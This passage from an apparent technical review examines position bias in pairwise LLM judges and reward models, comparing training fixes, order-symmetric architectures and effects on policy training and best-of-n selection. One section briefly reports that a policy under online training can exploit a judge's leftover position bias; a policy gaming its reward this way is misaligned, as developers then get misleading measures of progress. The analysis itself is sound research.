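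In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) process both orders of a pair in one batch and give a reward of 1 only if the model picks the right response both times. Suppose the model is right with probability p₁ when the better response comes first and p₂ when it comes second. Rewarding each order separately favours a high sum, p₁ + p₂, whereas the joint reward favours a high product, p₁p₂, if the two verdicts are independent. A model with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 has the same sum as one with 0.7 and 0.7, but a lower product (0.45 against 0.49). The joint reward also gives more weight to improving the weaker position. For the first model, a small increase in p₂ raises the product by 0.9 times its size, while the same increase in p₁ raises it by only 0.5 times.

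This reward does not help with the most extreme bias. A model that always picks the first response never earns the joint reward, so it gets no training signal. Cross-entropy does provide a signal in this case, and its gradient is strongest when the model is confidently wrong in one of the orders.

J1 was trained on 22,000 synthetic pairs. For 17,000 chat prompts, a language model produced the worse response by answering an altered version of the prompt. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response had a wrong final answer. The most direct comparison is with EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same pairs and also built on Llama models. The table gives the results for the 70-billion-parameter versions.

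| Benchmark | Orders that must be right | EvalPlanner | J1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | both | 56.6% | 60.0% | 3.4 |
| FollowBenchEval | both | 65.4% | 69.3% | 3.9 |
| PPE Correctness | one | 70.2% | 72.9% | 2.7 |
| PPE Preference | one | 65.6% | 66.3% | 0.7 |
| RM-Bench | one | 82.1% | 82.7% | 0.6 |
| RewardBench | one | 93.8% | 93.3% | −0.5 |

J1's largest gains were on JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, the two benchmarks that require the right verdict in both orders, as expected if the reward reduced position bias. However, these are the smallest benchmarks, with 350 and 205 pairs, so the gains amount to about 12 and 8 pairs. The pattern is less consistent for the 8-billion-parameter versions, where J1 gained 11.8 points on JudgeBench but only 3.0 on FollowBenchEval, less than its 5.3 on RM-Bench.

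J1 and EvalPlanner differ in how they were trained as well as in how they treat order. EvalPlanner learned in two rounds from fixed sets of preferred and rejected judgements, while J1 learned from judgements it generated during training. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version of J1 that scores one response at a time, from 0 to 10, which avoids position bias altogether. Training rewards this version for giving the better response the higher score.

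### Weighting updates by the current bias

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a generative reward model trained to judge creative writing, mostly in Chinese. To get example judgements, Jia and colleagues first had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score 1,000 pairs in both orders. Claude gave the first response the higher score about 60% of the time. They kept only the 500 pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders and fine-tuned Qwen3-32B-Base on the resulting 1,000 examples, in which the better response came first exactly half the time.

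The fine-tuned model still favoured the second response, even though the examples had no imbalance for it to learn. Perhaps the bias came from the base model and one pass over 1,000 examples was too little to remove it.

Reinforcement learning on balanced data then brought the share of verdicts for the first response close to 50%, but the share still varied from batch to batch. To reduce this variation, Jia and colleagues weighted the updates from correct verdicts. When the winner came first, they multiplied the update by twice the share of verdicts in the batch for the second response. When the winner came second, they used twice the share for the first response. If the model picks the first response in 60% of a batch, correct verdicts for the first response get a weight of 0.8 and correct verdicts for the second get 1.2. Wrong verdicts keep their ordinary weight.

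In plots by Jia and colleagues, the share varied visibly less with the weighting than without it. The comparison is unusually clean because it seems to change only the treatment of order. But it does not show how many verdicts depend on order, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the share. Showing that the weighting reduces flips would require a swap test on new pairs.

Two other choices may have limited what the model could learn about order. Jia and colleagues selected about 10,000 of their 30,000 writing pairs, favouring those with a large quality gap, but flips are most common on close pairs. They also discarded any prompt on which the model's sampled verdicts were all correct or all incorrect. If the model always picks whichever response comes first in a pair, its verdicts are all correct in one order and all incorrect in the other, so this filter removes both copies.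 By the late stages it was removing more than 95% of prompts, and the researchers had to stop training early. Most of these prompts may have been easy, but the filter treats easy pairs and pairs decided entirely by position the same way.

### More training data

Consistency may also improve with more training data. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, trained a family of judges called FARE on 2.5 million examples, about a third of them pairwise comparisons. They report that robustness to response order emerges only with large amounts of data. They saw this both in FARE-8B and in an earlier development run that started from a different model.

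Training improved FARE-8B more on the two benchmarks that require a correct judgment in both orders than on the two that use a single order. The share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose from 48.3% to 55.7% on JudgeBench and from 40.6% to 51.1% on ReasoningJudgeBench. The single-order gains were 3.3 and 1.1 points. FARE-8B's starting model had already beaten the 8-billion-parameter version of J1 on JudgeBench (42.0%), so comparing the finished judges reveals little about their training methods.

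More training data affects a model's accuracy as well as how it treats order. The share of pairs that a model gets right in both orders equals its average accuracy minus half its flip rate, so the share can rise through higher accuracy, fewer flips or both. A larger content part alone could explain FARE's gains, as with the image and video judges.

FARE's training method may also contribute. In each round, the model writes four judgements for every input, and the developers keep one correct judgement and discard inputs that have none. A biased model fails more often when the better response is in the position it is biased against, so more of the remaining inputs have the winner in the other position. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time when the winner comes first and 19% when it comes second, which corresponds to an order part of about 2.2. At least one of four judgements is correct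 on nearly all inputs where the winner comes first and on 57% where it comes second. By the earlier formula for unbalanced data, the best order part for the next round is log(1/0.57), or 0.56. If the content part stays the same, another round reduces the order part to 0.04. Several rounds could therefore remove most of the bias without an explicit consistency term, although real training won't reach the minimum loss in each round. Jia and colleagues avoided the imbalance by keeping a pair only if Claude judged it correctly in both orders.

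### Agreement without labels

*ConsistRM* trains generative reward models without human labels, using each model's agreement with itself as the training signal. The model writes eight judgements for every pair. The training label is the sign of the sum of the average vote and the pair's average label from earlier rounds. For example, if the votes are 5 to 3 for the first response, their average is 0.25 in its favour. If past labels average 0.5 in favour of the second response, the new label favours the second. Judgements that match the label receive a reward of 1, and the others receive −1. Matching judgements whose reasoning is most similar to the rest of the group receive an extra 0.1.

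ConsistRM's training does not compare verdicts across the two orders. A model that always picks the first response gives the same verdict each time it sees a pair in the same order, and training on those verdicts as labels reinforces the bias. Even so, consistency across orders improved. Averaged over RewardBench and JudgeBench, Qwen3-4B was right in both orders on 59.9% of pairs before training. Ordinary reinforcement learning with human labels raised this by 1.4 points, and ConsistRM raised it by 5.3.

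The two methods differ in where their labels come from and in the reward for similar reasoning, but neither treats order specially, so comparing them does not test a remedy for position bias. Much of the gain seems to come from the reasoning reward. On JudgeBench, the model scored 51.1% with human labels, 52.0% with self-generated labels alone, and 56.1% with self-generated labels plus the reasoning reward. With Qwen3-8B, ConsistRM's advantage over the human-label baseline on JudgeBench was smaller, at 0.5 or 1.5 points depending on which of two published figures is right. Simple majority voting did about as well there, with 56.8%.

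### Consistent but wrong

One objection to all training for agreement is that a model can agree with itself and be wrong. ConsistRM reports accuracy on RewardBench both in a single order and under the stricter rule, which requires the model to choose correctly in both orders. If the single-order accuracy is close to the average over both orders, these two figures can be used to estimate how often the model chooses the wrong response in both orders.

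| Qwen3-4B on RewardBench | Accuracy in a single order | Right in both orders | Right in only one | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.6% | 69.7% | 17.8% | 12.5% |
| Human labels | 80.0% | 71.4% | 17.2% | 11.4% |
| ConsistRM | 80.3% | 74.2% | 12.2% | 13.6% |

ConsistRM flipped on 5.0 percentage points fewer pairs than the model trained on human labels. It was right in both orders on 2.8 points more pairs and wrong in both on 2.2 points more, so only slightly more than half of the reduction in flips went to correct verdicts. With 2,985 test pairs, the increase in wrong verdicts could be due to chance. But the pattern is what one would expect if training makes verdicts on close pairs consistent without making the model better at judging them. If a model replaced every flip with a coin toss and kept the result in both orders, its share of pairs right in both orders,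 the stricter score, would rise by half the flip rate, while its average accuracy would stay the same.

How serious the objection is depends on whether correctness is judged against the labels or the model's own verdicts. J1 avoids this problem because it gives no reward to a model that is wrong in one or both orders.

The penalty in Pairwise-RL does not use labels, so a model can reduce it in undesirable ways. A model that gives every response a 50% chance has a penalty of zero. Greater confidence also lowers the penalty, even if the order part stays the same. With an order part of 1, the penalty falls from 0.21 to 0.01 as the content part goes from 0 to either 3 or −3. When the content part favours the wrong response, the penalty therefore pushes it further in the wrong direction. This push is tiny at a weight of 0.1. If the content part is −0.5 and the order part is 1, the cross-entropy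 term pushes towards the right answer about 80 times as hard. Using a much larger weight, or applying the penalty to unlabelled pairs, would be riskier.

Self-training has no such counterweight. *ConsistRM* cites earlier research on "spurious consensus", in which majority voting misleads because a model's answers are too similar. A shared preference for one position would naturally make them so. The paper's majority-voting baseline lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RMB, a general preference benchmark, from 78.8% to 74.2%. The developers attribute the baseline's weak results to growing bias in the self-generated labels. Adding labels from earlier rounds seems to help, since removing them from ConsistRM lowered its average score on five benchmarks by 3.2 points.

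Training a model not to flip also removes the signal that the agreement rule uses to identify doubtful verdicts. If the model has learned to give the same wrong answer in both orders, the rule can't detect the error.

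## Models that are antisymmetric by construction

Training can reduce position bias but cannot rule it out. An architecture can rule it out if swapping the two responses flips the sign of the score for any setting of the weights. Scalar reward models have this property, but they score each response separately and cannot represent cyclic preferences. Several other designs keep the guarantee and remove at least one of these restrictions. The symmetry can be proved in a line or two of algebra, but its effect on accuracy is harder to determine because most experiments compare one order-symmetric model with another.

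### Subtracting the two orders inside the network

Subtraction turns any joint network into an order-symmetric one. Let g(A,B) be the number the network outputs when A comes first, and define the score as

s(A,B) = ½ [g(A,B) − g(B,A)]

Swapping the responses gives ½ [g(B,A) − g(A,B)], which is −s(A,B).

This is the content part of g, which log-odds averaging also computes. With averaging, the network learns from single passes, and the developer subtracts one output from the other only after training. In an odd network (one whose output changes sign when the input order is swapped), the loss applies to the difference itself, so the gradient flows through both passes.

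*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models this way. It puts the prompt and both responses into one template, and a language model turns the text into a number S. If c is the text with the preferred response first and r is the text with it second, the loss is −log σ(S(c) − S(r)). The paper leaves out the factor of ½, which only rescales the score.

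With ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)) as before, swap augmentation minimises ½[ℓ(c + o) + ℓ(c − o)], where c and o are now the content and order parts of g. Training on the difference, with the factor of ½, minimises ℓ(c), which doesn't depend on the order part. A dataset that always lists the winner first therefore does no harm, because a network that outputs the same number for every input gets a score of 0 and a loss of 0.693, so it can't bring the loss near zero by always favouring the first response. But training also doesn't keep the order part small. If g(A,B) is 6 and g(B,A) is 5, the score is 0.5 and A has a 62% chance of winning, but a single pass through g would give the first response a more than 99% chance in both orders.

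An odd joint network therefore always needs two passes per pair. A model trained with swap augmentation can run on one pass if the developer accepts some remaining bias. Both methods take the same number of passes in training.

Kumar and colleagues report that the model agrees with people better when it compares both responses than when it scores each separately, but they give no figures. No experiment here tests whether training through both passes helps. That would require comparing an odd joint network with an ordinary joint network that has the same base model and data and averages over both orders at inference.

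Their results show that a model with no position bias can still have other large biases. They tested a model built on Llama-2-7B and trained on preferences from a legal-advice forum. It compared two copies of the same answer, one of which began with the irrelevant sentence "I am a woman." It preferred that copy 98.8% of the time. With "I am a man." the figure was 93.0%. Reversing the order of each comparison gave exactly the complementary percentages, as the design requires.

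A version that takes less compute encodes each response once, on its own, then subtracts the two vectors and applies an odd function to the difference. Kirin did this with a linear probe that has no constant term, so its score is w·h(A) − w·h(B), where h is the hidden state for a response and w is a list of learned weights. As he points out, this is a scalar reward model, since w·h is a score for each response. Unlike the linear probe, a nonlinear network can represent cycles. It stays antisymmetric if every layer has an odd activation, such as tanh, and no added constants, because each layer then satisfies f(−z) = −f(z), and so does the whole network.

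### Separate vectors joined by a skew-symmetric form

Zhang and colleagues also encode each response once. Their General Preference Model (GPM) gives each response a short vector instead of a single score, and compares two vectors using a fixed skew-symmetric matrix. The matrix consists of 2×2 blocks, each with the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Multiplying by a block turns the vector (a₁, a₂) into (−a₂, a₁), which is a quarter turn. The score is the inner product of A's turned vector with B's original vector. For a single block, this is

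s(A,B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Comparing a response with itself gives a₁a₂ − a₂a₁ = 0. Swapping the responses gives b₁a₂ − b₂a₁, which is −s(A,B). The score is the area of the parallelogram spanned by the two vectors, with a sign that depends on which vector comes first.

With k blocks, each response has 2k coordinates, and the model computes a weighted sum of the block scores. The weights depend only on the prompt, so they are the same in both orders, and swapping the responses still flips the sign of the total. Zhang and colleagues intend the blocks to capture different aspects of quality, such as helpfulness and style, with the prompt determining how much each one matters.

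The Bradley-Terry model is a special case. If each response has the vector (r, 1), where r is its scalar score, the formula gives r(A) × 1 − 1 × r(B), the usual difference in scores.

Unlike Bradley-Terry, a single block can also represent a cycle. Place three responses at equal distances around a circle:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.866)
- C = (−0.5, −0.866)

Then s(A,B) = 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866. The same calculation gives s(B,C) = 0.433 + 0.433 = 0.866 and s(C,A) = 0 + 0.866 = 0.866. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with a probability of 70%. The three scores add up to 2.6, but they would add up to zero if each were the difference between two responses' scalar scores.

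Zhang and colleagues prove that enough blocks can represent any pattern of preferences. They show that K vectors with 2K coordinates each can reproduce any K × K skew-symmetric table of target scores. Their construction sets the first coordinate of response i's vector to 1 in block i and 0 in every other block. It sets the second coordinate in block j to minus half the target score for i against j. When the model compares i and j, only blocks i and j contribute, and each contributes half the target score.

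The theorem guarantees that suitable vectors exist for a finite set of responses, but not that a network can learn them, and the number of coordinates it uses grows with the number of responses. Zhang and colleagues use two to eight coordinates. Because a skew-symmetric matrix always has even rank, eight coordinates are enough for any scores among nine responses, but not for every set of scores among ten. Zhang and colleagues also scale every vector to length 1, which limits the possible scores further.

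The larger drawback is that the network cannot compare the two responses directly. It encodes A without seeing B, so if the responses differ by a few words, the effect of those words has to show up in a handful of numbers.

### Results for the General Preference Model

Zhang and colleagues trained GPM and a Bradley-Terry reward model from the same base models on the same roughly 80,000 preference pairs. The table gives the models' average scores on RewardBench.

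| Base model | Bradley-Terry | GPM, 2 coordinates | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 74.85% | 80.33% | 80.43% | 82.29% | 81.00% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.56% | 91.37% | 91.60% | 91.86% | 91.90% |

The headline gains of 7.44 and 1.34 points come from the best of four vector sizes, chosen by test score. But every size beat Bradley-Terry, by at least 5.48 points with the smaller base model and 0.81 with the larger one.

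The gain is less certain for the larger model. Zhang and colleagues also varied whether the vectors had length 1 and whether the block weights depended on the prompt. Three of the 16 resulting versions of the 8-billion-parameter model scored below Bradley-Terry, the lowest at 90.18%. The version with the highest average did better than Bradley-Terry in chat (93.58% against 88.55%) but slightly worse on safety and reasoning.

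None of these gains can come from order symmetry, because the Bradley-Terry model is order-symmetric too. They could come from the extra coordinates, from the ability to represent cycles, or from training differences such as the scaling of the score. Zhang and colleagues test GPM only against Bradley-Terry models, so their results don't show how it compares with a joint model.

A separate test shows that GPM can learn cycles. The researchers built four small datasets of cyclic preferences from responses already rated for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction following. They created the cycles by changing the criterion between comparisons, for example preferring A to B for honesty and B to C for helpfulness. GPM reached 100% accuracy on all four datasets, while Bradley-Terry reached between 50.0% and 62.9%. A ranking can satisfy at most two of the three preferences in a three-way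 cycle, so the scalar model could not have done much better. Because the researchers constructed the cycles, the test does not show how often cycles occur in ordinary preference data.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin et al., 2026) uses GPM to train a policy. For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses, and GPM encodes each one once. The eight resulting vectors give the scores for all 56 ordered pairs, whereas an odd joint network would need 56 passes. The method then averages each response's scores against the other seven, separately in each of three blocks. Because every pair contributes a score and its negative, these averages sum to zero within each block. The method rescales the averages so that no block dominates, then combines them into one training signal.

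The resulting policy had a length-controlled win rate of 56.51% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4-turbo compares a model's answers with reference answers. A policy trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and a Bradley-Terry model of the same size reached 41.92%. The way the new method uses the three blocks probably matters more than GPM itself. With two earlier training algorithms, 8-billion-parameter GPMs led to lower length-controlled win rates than Bradley-Terry models (38.98% against 40.37%, and 39.45% against 42.55%).

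### Skew-symmetric kernels

Statisticians have built the same symmetry into Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A Gaussian process's kernel is a formula for how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. For a preference function, each input is a pair of responses.

Suppose each response has an unknown scalar quality u, and k(A,C) is the covariance between u(A) and u(C). The covariance between the score differences s(A,B) = u(A) − u(B) and s(C,D) = u(C) − u(D) is then

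k(A,C) − k(A,D) − k(B,C) + k(B,D)

Swapping A and B changes the sign of this preference kernel, so s(A,B) + s(B,A) has zero variance and every function drawn from the Gaussian process is order-symmetric. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) traces the kernel to work by Houlsby and colleagues in 2011. Like Bradley-Terry, the kernel assumes a ranking.

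They also describe a kernel from 2010 that keeps the symmetry and allows cycles, which Chau and colleagues used in a Gaussian process in 2022. One way to obtain such a kernel is to start with a process over ordered pairs whose kernel is k(A,C) × k(B,D) and apply the odd-network formula to it. Apart from a constant factor, the result is

k(A,C) × k(B,D) − k(A,D) × k(B,C)

This has the same form as the score for one GPM block, a difference of two products that changes sign when A and B are swapped.

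Gaussian processes also estimate their own uncertainty, which most neural preference models do not. However, standard methods for fitting Gaussian processes are slow on large datasets, because the computation grows with the cube of the number of comparisons. Benavoli and Azzimonti note that a model of pairs, which does not assume a ranking, needs a lot of data to learn that preferences are mostly transitive, whereas transitivity is built into a scalar model.

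### Attention that ignores the order of the responses

A joint model can also read both responses in one pass and treat them alike, provided neither the attention mask nor the position encodings depend on which comes first. Wang and colleagues introduced such a method, PINE, in 2024. It works on existing language models without retraining and changes how attention works in every layer:

1. Tokens in each response can attend to the whole of the other response. Within a response, attention remains causal.
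2. When a token in A attends to earlier text, the model numbers the positions as if A came last and B came before it. For a token in B, the roles are reversed.
3. For tokens after both responses, the response that attracts more attention gets the nearer position. The model measures this attention without position encodings and averages it over the length of the response. Adding it up instead replaced the position bias with a length bias in early trials.

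Neither these rules nor the word vectors that enter the first layer depend on the order in the prompt. If a layer's inputs don't depend on that order, its outputs don't either, so by induction the final output is the same in both orders.

Wang and colleagues tested PINE on RewardBench with language models prompted to act as judges. They report the largest gains on the reasoning questions, where PINE mostly scored 8 to 10 points higher than a run with the responses in random order. The table shows the results for the models with at least 8 billion parameters, along with the mean of the two fixed orders.

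| Model | Better response first | Better response second | Mean of the two | Random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen-1.5-32B | 78.3% | 73.6% | 76.0% | 66.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |
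| Qwen-1.5-110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |

The random-order figures are hard to explain, because four of the six are lower than both fixed-order results. Measured against the mean of the two fixed orders, PINE's gain is much smaller and less consistent, with an average of 1.5 points and a range of −6.9 to +6.5.

PINE also took about twice as long as ordinary inference, so it saved no time compared with scoring both orders. Wang and colleagues had not optimised their code, so a faster version may be possible. Across all of RewardBench, PINE was slightly more accurate than combining both orders, with 66.7% against 65.9% for Llama-3-8B and 61.5% against 61.3% for Qwen-1.5-7B. Some judges followed instructions less well under PINE, for example by answering the user's question instead of comparing the responses.

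A simpler way to treat the responses alike is to block attention between them and start both at the same position number. Without retraining, this did worse than PINE, scoring 61.7% with Llama-3-8B. In *Set-LLM*, Egressy and Stühmer (2025) fine-tune models for a similar design. The options in a multiple-choice question all start at the same position number and cannot attend to each other. Each option and the question can attend to each other, so information can still pass between options through the question's tokens, which takes at least two layers.

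When the options share position numbers, blocking attention between them keeps the model from mixing up their contents. Suppose one text calls Paris great and London awful, and another says the reverse. If the statements about the two cities start at the same position and every token can attend to every other, "great" and "awful" have the same position number, and the model cannot match each word to its city.

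The proof of symmetry is that each token keeps the same position number and can attend to the same tokens after a swap, so it computes the same weighted average. Rounding can still break the symmetry, because reordering the tokens changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Egressy and Stühmer trained their models with 16-bit numbers but evaluated them with 32-bit numbers, which is slower, and found no inconsistencies.

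They tested five base models on four multiple-choice benchmarks. PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, is the most relevant here because its questions have two options. The table covers four of the five models, and the flip rates are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Base model | Ordinary model, mean over both orders | Ordinary model, right in both orders | Ordinary model, flip rate | Set-LLM |
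|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79.6% | 71.3% | 16.5% | 81.7% |
| Gemma-2B | 84.0% | 77.3% | 13.3% | 85.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 86.9% | 81.7% | 10.4% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.8% | 86.3% | 9.0% | 91.6% |

Set-LLM was 0.8 to 2.1 points more accurate than an ordinary model that sees each question in a random order. It also beat a majority vote over both orders, but with two options the vote breaks ties at random and, like the agreement rule, is no more accurate on average than a single pass. Averaging the log-odds could have been more accurate than the vote. It would have matched Set-LLM, by the formula for the gain from averaging, if the content part were right on 59% to 64% of the flipped questions, which is close to the figure for Kirin's evaluator. Set-LLM may therefore be no more accurate than both-order averaging, though it needs only one pass.

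### Why the responses still need labels

An encoder that ignores order cannot produce a verdict on its own. If it outputs a single score, swapping the responses leaves that score unchanged, so s(B,A) = s(A,B). Order symmetry also requires s(B,A) = −s(A,B), and only a score of zero satisfies both. The model therefore needs some way to identify which response the score favours.

Egressy and Stühmer removed the numbers from the options in their prompts because numbering implies an order. A model can identify a short option by repeating its text, but this would be impractical for a response of several hundred words. Wang and colleagues labeled the responses Assistant A and Assistant B in their judging prompt and asked for a letter.

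If each label stays with its response, reordering the responses no longer matters, but swapping the labels still can, because the model may prefer the letter A wherever it appears. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024), which changes the mask and position encodings of Llama 2 models without retraining them, warns that numbering the options removes its guarantee of order independence. This could be a serious limitation for models like gpt-3.5-turbo, whose bias seemed to come mostly from the letters. Running the model again with the labels swapped would cancel a constant letter preference, but the method would then need two passes, like ordinary averaging.

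The proofs for PINE and Set-LLM suggest a way to avoid labels. In both designs, the vectors for a response's own tokens stay the same when the responses swap places. The same small output head could read a score from the end of each response, and the model could subtract one score from the other. If t(A | B) is the score for A when B is also in the input, then

s(A,B) = t(A | B) − t(B | A)

and a swap changes the sign. With PINE's attention, each response's score could depend directly on the other's text, all in a single pass. Neither paper tests this readout.

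### Whether reading both responses together is worth the cost

The table compares the cost of judging every pair among K responses.

| Design | Passes for K responses | Passes for K = 10 | Direct comparison of texts | Exact order symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | K | 10 | no | yes |
| General Preference Model | K | 10 | no | yes |
| Skew-symmetric kernel | K, to compute the inputs | 10 | no | yes |
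| Ordinary joint model, one order | K(K − 1)/2 | 45 | yes | no |
| Odd joint network | K(K − 1) | 90 | yes | yes |
| PINE with labels | K(K − 1)/2, each about twice as slow | 45 | yes | for positions, not labels |
| Set-LLM with labels | K(K − 1)/2 | 45 | only through shared text | for positions, not labels |

Joint designs need more computation because they compare the replies directly, so it matters how much direct comparison helps. Kirin compared two small networks that test only a limited form of it. One scores each reply separately from its hidden states and subtracts the scores, f(A) − f(B). The other takes both replies' hidden states, their difference and their element-by-element product, and uses the antisymmetric formula ½[g(A,B) − g(B,A)]. Both networks are exactly order-symmetric, so any gap in their performance reflects the benefit of seeing both replies together, not of symmetry.

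Before training either network, Kirin decided how to interpret the result. He would conclude that the network that reads both replies had an advantage if the 95% interval for its lead lay entirely above zero. If the interval lay entirely below one point, he would rule out an advantage larger than one point. Any other result would leave the question unresolved.

By this rule, the 0.7-point lead of the network that reads both replies was unresolved, because its interval ran from 0.0 to 1.4. In two secondary comparisons, the lead was −0.3 points (−1.0 to 0.4) with hidden states from more stages of the language model and 0.0 points (−0.7 to 0.7) with a different version of the language model. Both of these intervals exclude a lead of more than one point.

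The networks may have been too constrained to benefit from receiving both replies as input. In the main comparison, both networks did best with the smallest size and the strongest penalty on large weights that Kirin tried, so settings outside that range might have given a different result. More importantly, the language model had already condensed each reply into averaged hidden states before either network received it. A full joint model can compare the replies word by word, and this experiment does not measure how much that helps.

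Kirin's earlier results also show how exact symmetry can make a testing mistake worse. He included each pair twice in his linear probe's data, once as the difference between the replies' hidden states and once as the negative of that difference, then split these rows at random between training and testing. The test set therefore contained mirror images of training rows, and an odd probe that gets a row right also gets its mirror image right. The probe appeared to be 84.5% accurate, and Kirin had cited its exact sign change as a safeguard. Its accuracy fell to 61.5% after he kept both rows of each pair on the same side of the split and corrected how he shortened long conversations.

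## Order bias in policy training and response selection

Developers use joint preference models mainly to train a policy or to pick the best of several responses. The harm from position bias in these uses depends on the model's flip rate and on how developers decide which response comes first.

### The warning from online training

Tang and colleagues' preference models kept some position bias after training. They found that online training "can easily exploit such remaining bias" if it relies on verdicts from a single order, so they scored every pair in both orders and applied the comparison rule. They don't describe what the policy did or report a run with single-order verdicts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

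It is also unclear how the policy exploited the bias. In their online algorithm, the current policy writes both responses and the preference model picks the winner. If the order is random, a preference for the first response helps each kind of response as often as it hurts. This makes the training signal noisier but doesn't push the policy in any particular direction. The policy can exploit the bias only if what it writes is linked to where its response appears.

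Such a link exists if the policy's response always comes before the opponent's. The reward is then σ(c + o), where c is the content part and o is the order part. The policy can raise c by writing better responses, or o by writing responses that gain more from coming first.

Position bias can also distort measurements of progress. Tang and colleagues measured each policy's win rate against a fixed baseline on 2,048 prompts. If the policy's response always came first and the order part were always 1, a policy that wrote the same responses as the baseline would have an average win probability of 73% instead of 50%.

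The problem may grow during training. In the same experiments, the preference model became less accurate as the policy's responses drifted from the data the preference model had trained on. If the content part shrinks on these unfamiliar responses, more pairs will flip.

### A controlled experiment with image generators

*One Worse Image Flips the Winner* measures the effect of order by training image generators with different rewards from the same judge. The judge is Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model prompted to compare two images. Each generator is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, trained with GRPO on groups of eight images per prompt.

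Three of the rewards come from pairwise comparisons:

- The one-order reward uses each of the 28 pairs once, with the lower-numbered image first. An image's reward is the share of its seven opponents that it beats.
- The two-order vote uses both orders and applies the agreement rule, so each image gets half a point if the pair flips.
- Swap-Pair adds up the log-odds from both orders, so the content part decides the winner even if the pair flips.

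A fourth reward has the judge rate each image alone from 1 to 10, which rules out position bias.

The researchers trained 16 generators on each reward for 200 steps, using a different random seed each time. They then used HPSv2.1, a separate model of human image preferences, to compare each generator's images with those of the untrained generator on 1,200 prompts. They also trained eight more generators on each pairwise reward for 600 steps.

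| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Win rate after 200 steps | Win rate after 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating each image alone | 8 | 56.2% | not run |
| One order | 28 | 62.6% | 68.1% |
| Two-order vote | 56 | 63.2% | 69.9% |
| Swap-Pair | 56 | 66.4% | 74.3% |

The one-order reward trailed Swap-Pair by 3.84 points after 200 steps, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.5. Adding the eight extra seeds narrowed the gap to 3.4 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 6.4. People preferred images from generators trained with Swap-Pair in 54.6% of 1,500 judgements.

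The one-order reward had a clear position bias: the image shown first won 62.5% of 716,800 comparisons. Image 1 was shown first in all seven of its comparisons and image 8 in none, so the mean reward fell from 0.625 for image 1 to 0.376 for image 8, even though the numbering is unrelated to quality. With Swap-Pair, the mean reward was 0.50 for every image number.

The researchers checked the one-order runs for coding errors and found none. They say the results are consistent with position bias but do not claim to have shown that it caused them.

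The generators improved considerably when trained on the one-order reward, despite its bias. Three generators trained on random rewards won only 42.2% of comparisons with the untrained generator, 20 percentage points less than those trained on the one-order reward. Generators trained on the one-order reward also did 6.4 points better than those trained on ratings of single images. The researchers attribute this gap to rating scores that are too coarse to separate similar images. A biased comparison can therefore be a better training signal than an unbiased rating, although a reward model trained to score single images might do better than this prompted judge.

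### Why removing the bias helped so little

The two-order vote is order-symmetric but beat the one-order reward by only 0.6 points. Swap-Pair makes the same 56 calls and scored another 3.2 points higher.

We would expect this from the average rewards. The one-order reward amounts to a single pass in random order, which on average gives the same credit as counting flipped pairs as ties. The vote therefore only removes noise, much of which training already averages out over many steps. Swap-Pair, however, changes the average reward because it uses the content part to choose a winner on flipped pairs.

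That extra information is modest. The researchers also tested the judge on 729 human-labeled image pairs from MJ-Bench. The judge's front accuracy was 86.6% and its back accuracy 45.1%, so at least 41.5% of the pairs flipped. Accuracy rose from 65.8% with a single pass in random order to 70.1% with both orders. By the earlier formula for the gain from averaging, the content part was right on at most 60% of the flipped pairs.

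The experiment is too noisy to confirm this explanation. Win rates had a standard deviation of about 5 points across seeds, so the vote's lead of 0.6 points is uncertain by roughly 3.7 points either way. The interval for Swap-Pair's lead over the vote runs from −0.5 to 6.9 points, and it still includes zero with 24 seeds or after 600 steps.

Results from a few runs can be misleading. Swap-Pair led a reward based on showing all eight images at once by 1.1 points over the first three seeds and by 11.4 over all 16. An experiment with one or two runs per method could easily miss a 4-point effect or get its direction wrong.

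The result is also less certain for other judges. Swap-Pair led by 2.2 points (interval −3.5 to 7.9) with the judge released alongside Pref-GRPO, an earlier method that uses one order. With the original judge and a different image generator, FLUX.1-dev, win rates were 62.7% for Swap-Pair and 57.6% for the one-order reward, over six seeds each.

Using both orders doubled the judging time and raised the total time per training step from 61.5 to 81.2 seconds. The one-order generators still scored lower when trained for longer, reaching 66.0% after 400 steps (6.8 GPU-hours), compared with 67.1% for the Swap-Pair generators after 200 steps (4.5 GPU-hours).

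### Choosing the best of eight

A preference model can also improve results without training the policy. In best-of-8 selection, the policy produces eight responses and the preference model picks one. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* tests this on 256 prompts. Scores run from 0%, for doing no better than a random pick, to 100%, for always picking the image that HPSv2.1 rates highest.

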